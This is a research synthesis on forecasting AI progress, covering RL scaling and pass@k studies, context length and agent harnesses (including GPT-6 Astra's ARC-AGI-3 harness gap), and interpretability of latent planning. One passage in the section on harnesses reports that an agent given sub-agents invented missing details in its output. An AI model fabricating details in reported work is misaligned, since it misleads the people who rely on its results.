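A model given many attempts may reach some correct answers by lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Guessing also can't explain much in programming, where code has to pass every test. The result is therefore hard to dismiss for the models and training runs they examined.

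Longer training produced different results in some cases. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 update steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the base model did not show. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

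Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in how often a model uses strategies it already has. The model solves more problems within a given number of attempts if training favours a rare strategy that works, and fewer if training suppresses it. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because they had only 16 base answers per question and could easily have missed a rare strategy.

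Researchers could study the chess models more closely because they could calculate the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why RL raised pass@1 without consistently raising pass@16. A move with 3% probability was available before training, but the model would have played it only about once in 33 attempts, too rarely to count as a reliable skill.

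### What changes when the model acts over many turns

Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that a model answers in a single response, and suggested that interaction with an environment might help RL create new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on questions that require an agent to use the result of one search to write the next. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of interaction per attempt, the RL-trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved.

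Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, which is too strong. On mathematics problems where the agent had no search tool, the same comparison showed three problems gained and three lost, so differences of a few problems can arise by chance. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The RL-trained agent solved nine that this model could not, and failed on one that this model solved.

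Zhu and colleagues found that, on four interactive tests, RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agents had few turns. To find out why, the researchers put the trained and base models in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. They then repeated the comparison after inserting a mistake.

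| Comparison | Programming over several turns | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the RL model chose the better next action | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks the RL model finished after a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Tasks the base model finished after a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |

RL made the agent better at recovering from errors, which is an essential part of multi-step planning, but did not improve its typical action. Zhu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model for the detailed comparison, and larger models may behave differently.

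Better error recovery can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose each of 100 steps goes wrong 10% of the time and any uncorrected error ruins the result. An agent that never recovers finishes about 0.003% of the time, and even 64 attempts give it less than a 0.2% chance. An agent that makes just as many errors but corrects 80% of them finishes 13% of the time. In practice, the second agent can do something that the first can't, although RL has only made it more reliable at correcting errors. Yue and colleagues may therefore be right about short mathematics problems, but a forecaster couldn't infer much about agents from that. An agent that achieves a high success rate by correcting its errors may also still be a poor choice for a task such as making payments, where a single mistake can be irreversible.

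### How far a training curve can be extended

Until 2025, developers had no equivalent for RL of the scaling laws that predict loss in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that succeed, R, as a function of the computation C spent on RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. Three separate runs of the same recipe suggested an error of about ±0.02 in the ceiling.

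That result is impressive but narrow, because the prediction covers only a doubling of computation and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents to future work. Changing the training recipe also changed the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. To predict the curve, a forecaster therefore needs to know the developer's recipe as well as how much computation it will use.

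Cheng and colleagues tested predictions of performance outside the training subject. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to predict results up to step 350, nearly double the computation. The predictions worked well in mathematics but were much less reliable in programming and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation fitted the early data about equally well. Because only the S-curve flattens, they could not tell from the early data whether progress was about to slow. One of their two models followed the straight line more closely, while the other began to level off.

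Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both grew linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that performance on tasks outside the training data also improved smoothly. The pass@16 result would count against the idea that RL always narrows a model's abilities, but it comes from a company announcing its own product. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that raw game scores did not improve smoothly, while Elo ratings, which measure relative skill, could be extrapolated over a hundredfold increase in computation. Accurate prediction may therefore depend as much on the measure chosen as on the curve fitted to it.

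Pretraining also affects what RL can achieve. In the chess experiments, models with a lower loss after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computation. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. This gives a developer some idea of how much RL will help before running it, at least on a known test.

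### Did progress speed up, and can the faster pace last?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models predicted later results best across these three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

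The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. The test also covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. This pattern fits the explanation that RL caused the acceleration but doesn't prove it, because developers also began letting models reason for longer at around the same time.

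Some forecasters expect the faster pace to end once RL takes a large share of training computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without any worked examples, used 3.75% as much computation for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If pretraining takes 100 units of computation and RL takes 3.75, ten times more RL raises the total by only about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by almost three and a half. If every tenfold increase brings a similar gain, as the straight-line results suggest, each later gain requires a much larger increase in total computation. RL can then grow only about as fast as total training computation, and progress should slow towards its earlier rate. METR's time horizons might then double roughly every 196 days, the rate METR finds over its full series.

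Developers have already made some of the easy increases in RL computation. OpenAI raised it more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Shen and colleagues found that the best share for RL rose with the total computation budget, from about 20% to 28% across their chess models. Those percentages are not a guide for leading language models, but they suggest that, beyond some point, a developer gains more by expanding pretraining and RL together than by expanding RL alone.

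The argument assumes that more computation is the main source of gains from RL. Better recipes can also raise the ceiling, as the change in arithmetic did, and so can larger models. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model passed the final score of their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL computation. So if spending on RL slowed, gains in ability would not have to slow as much.

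Data from 2026 do not yet show the predicted slowdown, though they would not reveal a modest one. Epoch AI's April analysis compared eight curves, none of which can represent progress that speeds up in 2024 and slows down later. METR's test suite is little help because even the expanded version was nearly saturated, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues still reported rapid improvement in skills relevant to AI research, which counts against a sharp slowdown by then. The argument for a slowdown remains plausible, but little evidence so far supports forecasts that the faster pace would end during 2026.

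### If the cause was a new method

Before September 2024, a forecaster who looked only at computation could not have predicted when reasoning models would arrive. That depended on how developers were training their next models, and most of that information was inside the companies. Trend lines became useful again once the method was public, but a forecaster who fitted one line through both the old and the new models would mistake part of the one-off jump for a lasting rate of growth.

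OpenAI had already tried RL on a web-browsing model in 2021, with little benefit. Judging by the chess results, one reason may be that RL achieves little when it starts from a weakly pretrained model. Learned human preferences are also a less exact reward than a set of tests. If this explanation is right, scale helped make an existing method work, and the next step could come from another known method that has so far disappointed.

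Besides checkable answers, forecasters can look for abilities where attempts take little time and compute and current models already succeed occasionally, because RL is more likely to improve these quickly. Pass@k can test for occasional success before training begins. A model that completes a task in 2% of attempts will probably complete it at least once in 100, even though an ordinary test would show it almost always failing. Occasional success is a reason to expect fast progress if a developer trains on the task, but it is much weaker evidence about neighbouring tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

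## How much does a longer context contribute?

An agent can correct an earlier mistake only if some record of it remains. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness has to supply the history again, including the task, tool results, errors and decisions so far. A longer context window lets the harness keep more of that history word for word. The harness has to store the rest elsewhere or lose it.

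If each step of the billing repair adds 2,000 tokens, the history fills the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, after 100 steps. If the harness then drops the oldest text, the agent soon loses its list of files that depend on the rounding helper, because it made that list early on.

The output limit also restricts how long a model can reason, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached it in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test. Google has since raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to 1 million for the model's successor, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. That removes one cause of failure, at least for problems a model can solve by reasoning for longer.

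### What longer text costs

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. In standard attention, the model compares each token with itself and every token before it, and takes most information from the closest matches. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which the model repeats in many layers. Making the text 100 times longer, from 10,000 tokens to 1 million, increases the number of comparisons about 10,000 times, from about 50 million to 500 billion per layer.

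Software can reduce the computation by saving the intermediate results for text that the model has already processed. Without that, the 100-step repair would involve processing about 10 million tokens, because the model would process the first step's text 100 times, the second step's 99 times, and so on. But the saved results take up memory in proportion to the length of the text, and the model still has to compare each new token with all of them. In some models, certain layers compare each token only with nearby or selected tokens, which takes less computation but can miss the relevant one.

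The model also has to represent each token's position. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates a token's internal vectors by angles proportional to its position, so that the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Some angles change quickly from one token to the next, while others change so slowly that they don't complete a full rotation within even the longest training text. At greater distances, these slower angles reach values that did not occur in training.

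One remedy, position interpolation, multiplies every position by L/L′, where L is the old maximum length and L′ the new one. Extending a model from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 gives a factor of 1/4, so position 20,000 becomes 5,000, which is within the range the model was trained on. But neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, which makes word order harder to distinguish. Later methods mostly stretch the angles that change slowly with position and leave the fast-changing ones alone. Developers usually follow this with extra training on long texts, but few texts contain a passage that depends on something 200,000 tokens earlier, so the model gets little practice at using information from that far back.

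### How much of the window is usable

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end of the stack. RULER, a 2024 test, made the search harder by hiding several facts or by asking the model to follow a chain of variables through a long text. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the relevant passage, which make searching easy. For example, a text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question would ask who has been to Paris. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) writes that RULER and NoLiMa generally show that models use far less context effectively than their advertised windows suggest.

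Current models do much better, but they still do worse on longer texts. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of connections in a network, and the model has to trace paths through it. On texts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Google's own figures are 84.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported in ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives the same three models 99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6%, presumably because those scores include or consist of shorter texts. The article doesn't state a length, and a long-context score is close to useless without one.

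Tracing paths through a fixed list is still far from working as an agent, because an agent has to decide what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapted 15 realistic tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. It kept the instructions the same while increasing the relevant websites, files and messages from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

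| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed only a third as many tasks at the 128K size as at 8K, even though its attempts at 128K took about 101,000 tokens on average, less than a tenth of its context window. Lack of room therefore can't be the main reason it failed. Some of the failures that Zeng and colleagues describe look like carelessness. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that stocked more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

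The drop from 96.0% to 14.7% overstates the effect of length alone, because an agent in a larger environment also has more courses to check, more exams to match and more chances to miss one. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may decline less.

### What harnesses keep and what they lose

The crudest way to save context space is to delete old tool results, but the agent then has to repeat a call if it needs the result again. Many harnesses instead use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. This loses details whose importance only becomes clear later. For example, "Fixed rounding in the shared helper" is a fair summary of the billing repair, but it omits the tax reports the agent still had to check.

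Notes in files keep the exact wording, but only of what the agent chose to write down, and they help only if the agent later opens the file. With retrieval, software searches stored text for passages related to the current step. It can miss a relevant passage that uses different words, much as models do in NoLiMa. A sub-agent, a second agent with a fresh context, can take over part of a job and return a short result. The sub-agent has only the information the main agent passed on, and the main agent doesn't see how the sub-agent reached its answer.

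Zeng and colleagues tried several of these at the 128K size. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% without them, 40.0% with old tool results deleted, 36.0% with compaction and 44.0% with memory files. With 75 attempts, differences of this size could easily be chance. Its score rose most, to 49.3%, when it could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result. The same method raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%. Part of that gain may have little to do with memory, because a program that loops through every page of a catalogue won't stop after the first hundred products.

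Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with sub-agents, falling from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework, which offers both sub-agents and compaction. On some tasks it launched many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, had to redo the work itself, and invented some of the missing details.

The best amount of context to keep seems to depend on the agent. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used RL to train a separate model that edits an agent's context, leaving the agent unchanged. Strong agents did better with a fuller history, while weaker ones needed heavier compression.

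### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, one in each of two harnesses. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and it compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, ran the model in both harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at several levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

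| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort levels. The gap between the columns is 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. The model and the games were the same, so the harness must account for most of the gap. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but luck is a poor explanation for gaps this large at every effort level.

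Keeping the right information seems to have helped Astra, but the gap is not evidence that it needed more text. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's context management.

OpenAI had described the problem five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself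 and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later scores for Astra are consistent with it.

Neither organisation reported the separate effects of the two changes. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at the "none" setting (the bottom row of the table), there is nothing to retain, and compaction would have to explain most of the gain. This is a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't say exactly what the harness preserves at that setting.

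The gap is also a flawed measure of memory. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning, so the standard harness both removes information and puts Astra in a situation it was not trained for. An agent trained to rely on its own notes might lose much less. The games are also unusually easy to summarise, because their rules are fixed and Astra could record them in a compact shorthand of its own. A large code repository contains many more details that might matter later.

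Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a gain over Sol that OpenAI's context management can't explain. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's settings in July because they are available to all its customers and were not designed for the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he concedes that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

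### Length and number of steps

Long tasks have more text and more steps than short ones, and errors can build up over the steps even when nothing is forgotten. To measure the effect of context length, a researcher has to vary the amount of text and the number of steps separately.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the closest thing to a clean test, a 2025 experiment on web agents. When researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history of interactions, success fell from as much as 40–50% to below 10%, although the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated useless actions, which are failures of planning more than of search. Extra context can therefore greatly reduce success even when the task itself stays the same length.

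Other evidence shows that the number of steps also matters. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on software tasks that required different numbers of interdependent repairs. Context length grew little beyond four levels of repairs, but scores kept falling. Scores also fell as the number of levels increased among attempts with contexts of similar length.

Mittal goes further and attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than to length. Models followed a series of instructions, such as updates to account balances, with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by about 0.50 with the shortened one. This is a good reason to avoid careless trimming, but it doesn't support Mittal's explanation for the decline. Shortening the history removed information that the models may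 have needed, and no condition added irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same. The models were also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the comparison left out the one task that used tools.

The separate contribution of context is therefore not well measured. A better experiment would give one current model the same long tasks with its context window capped at 32,000, 128,000 and 1 million tokens, each with and without compaction. Even that would not settle how much of the progress of the past four years came from longer windows, because developers changed the training and the harnesses at the same time. A forecaster has no good basis for estimating how much a window ten times larger would lengthen the tasks a new model can complete.

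## What happens inside a model when it plans?

A model's reasoning text shows some of its planning, but a model could also plan in its activations without writing anything down. Researchers have found a few clear cases of this latent planning. In the best-supported cases in language models, the model selects a word before writing the few words that lead up to it.

### Why a readable future is not a plan

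Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small program trained to predict a model's later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. The probe used only the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would mention. It scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 for one of Meta's Llama-3 models.

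The probe had picked up information at the last token of the prompt, but the models hardly used it there. Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If the model had chosen its animal before it started writing and stored the choice there, it should now have written about the other animal. That happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tried, and the original animal usually stayed in the sentence. The models may not have needed a plan, since a phrase like "small, curious" suits almost any animal.

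Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching. It gives stronger evidence than a probe, which can predict that a story will mention a fox by detecting a forest setting in the activations, since foxes are more likely in forest stories. In patching, the prompt stays the same, so if a researcher changes only some activations and the output changes, those activations must have contributed. The method can still mislead, because a model may hold its choice in several places, so that changing one has little effect, or because a crude change may disrupt the model so badly that its output doesn't reflect how it normally works. Careful experiments therefore include control runs with irrelevant changes.

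### Features and circuits

A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't just look for an "accountant" neuron. Instead they train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of part of the model. The transcoder has far more units than that part, but only a few are active at any moment. Each unit is called a feature and ideally responds to one concept. Given activations h, the transcoder computes feature values z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f typically turns negative numbers into zero, and outputs W_dec z + b_dec. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b so that this output stays close to the original model's while most values in z are zero. To remove the "accountant" feature, a researcher sets its value to zero, which gives a new list z′, and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the original model's activations.

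A feature circuit is a map of how features raise or lower one another on one prompt, ending at the token the model produces next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced such circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A circuit describes an imitation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the real model, which then answered "Sacramento". The model had identified the state as an intermediate step without writing it.

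### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

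When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated others that promote comparisons such as "like a", and without them the model used a transition that suited "habit".

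In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about grey clouds and rain, the "green" feature produced "And all the world is wet and green." The "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

These experiments show that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers choose for it, and the couplet is good evidence that latent planning exists in a commercial language model. But this is little evidence of how often the model plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the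 prompts they have tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen measured how latent planning changes with size in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study. Their definition of latent planning has two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before it. When a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so this is only forward planning.

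The main test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as the person who handles financial records. The right article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. The "an" cases are informative because a model that always writes "a" gets all the others right.

| Size of Qwen-3 model (parameters) | Success when the answer was "an" | Features for the planned word in the "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
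| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None | Rarely active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Partial, rising with size | Many when the model was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Many in both cases |

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the planning features directly. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an" where it was correct, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Amplifying the same number of random features didn't help. Changing the planning features made little difference when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

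The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly favours "an" because the two words often appear together. They froze the model's other features so that the planning features could act only directly. Removing the planning features then did less harm to performance, and amplifying them lowered performance as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features that deal with the choice of article.

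The models might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case writing "an" would just start a long word. That explanation fits a second task less well. The prompt gave the number of dogs and how many had left, and the model had to write "there is 1" or "there are 3". Some small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could subtract but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. The larger models got both the number and the verb right, and their planning features again affected the choice of verb.

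The ability did not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, the model had to choose between "el" and "la" for a noun it had not yet written. When the less common "la" was correct, even the 14-billion-parameter model chose it at most 60% of the time. The model had few planning features for these nouns, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases common in their training text.

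Couplets gave even weaker results. Given 985 first lines, the largest model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, certain features made it attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the sound it had to match. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

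To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the words leading up to it had done little to make that rhyme more likely. The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances, for phrases such as "in the night". But when they used such features to steer the largest model in ordinary prose, only about 10% of its outputs contained the intended word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit.

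### Could the features have served as an early warning?

Someone who had only the 8-billion-parameter model could have amplified its planning features, seen it write "an" in the right places, and correctly predicted that a somewhat larger model would do so unaided. But ordinary scores supported much the same prediction, because success on the "an" cases was already rising steadily with model size. A warning would have been most useful at 1.7 billion parameters, where the score was still zero, but the planning features were seldom active in that model. The researchers also knew which word to look for in every example, which nobody can know for an ability they haven't thought of.

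Probes can also give false alarms by detecting a plan that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on couplets. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break with a probe, and the signal became stronger with model size in all three families. They then patched the line-break activations from one first line into another that ended in a different word, such as "fright" instead of "fear". In Google's Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters, patching every layer at the line break switched the rhyme 67% of the time. The rate was 1% in the largest Qwen-3 model tested and 2% in the largest Llama-3 model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

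Based on the probe, one would expect the largest tested model in each family to use the line break, but only Gemma did, and it wasn't the largest of the three. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, but they don't know why the other families lack this mechanism. They used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

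The study leaves open whether the Qwen and Llama models plan, because Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed. A model could keep looking back at "fright" while it writes and still prepare for "night". The study does show that a readable signal can grow across several model sizes without the models coming to use it. The amplification test is better in this respect, because the features at least have to change the output. It would count as a forecasting method only if someone published a prediction from a small model before testing the larger one.

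### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Game-playing networks provide clearer evidence that a neural network can look several actions ahead internally. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with software that searches possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the search switched off. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

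The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They replaced the network's activations at one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, doing this at the square where the third move would land had a large effect, on average enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the one with the largest effect had less than a third of that, measured in log odds. A probe could identify the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a copy of the network with random weights.

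Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in a network trained to play Sokoban, a game in which a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing this network the opening position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%, which is consistent with it using the extra time to plan. Parts of the network directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. Bush and colleagues intervened on the network in 200 hand-made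 levels and found a representation of the plan that affects its play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) ran causal tests on a much larger set of 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels.

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, but the later layers had shifted towards safer moves, and most of the solutions involved giving up a piece. When the researchers steered the network against that shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a planning mechanism is therefore a poor guide to how often a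 system will act on its plans. Ordinary tests can also underestimate what a network can work out.

Jenner and colleagues warn that their results don't support immediate conclusions about language models. A chess network receives the whole board as input, the rules never change, and its training rewards looking ahead. By contrast, an agent repairing a billing program has usually read only some of the files.

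### From one word to a day's work

The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break on average, while an agent's history can run to hundreds of thousands. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. Looking for longer plans is also slow because, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

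The models in these studies are small or old, so the strongest agents of 2026 may plan further ahead. One reason, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest but don't test in their experiments, is that reinforcement learning might put more pressure on a model than pretraining does to prepare its words in advance. In pretraining, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" from the training text when it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't affect that prediction. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the "a" it wrote.

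Still, there are good reasons to think that models rely mostly on written reasoning in long tasks. A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, 80 in the Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters. A result that first appears in layer 60 can influence only layers 61 to 80 of the tokens that follow. If the model writes the result down, all 80 layers can use it. Activations for earlier tokens also don't change when later ones arrive, so a latent plan formed before a test failed can't take the failure into account. The model has to form a new plan, and if the reasons for the old one exist only in activations, it may lose them when the harness shortens the history.

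Earlier results are consistent with this. The *ReAct* agent finished far fewer household games when researchers deleted the written thoughts from its worked examples. Models that reason in text before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, solved many times more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems than GPT-4.1 did. The text was not the only difference in either comparison, since deleting the thoughts also changed the format of the examples and R1 had different training.

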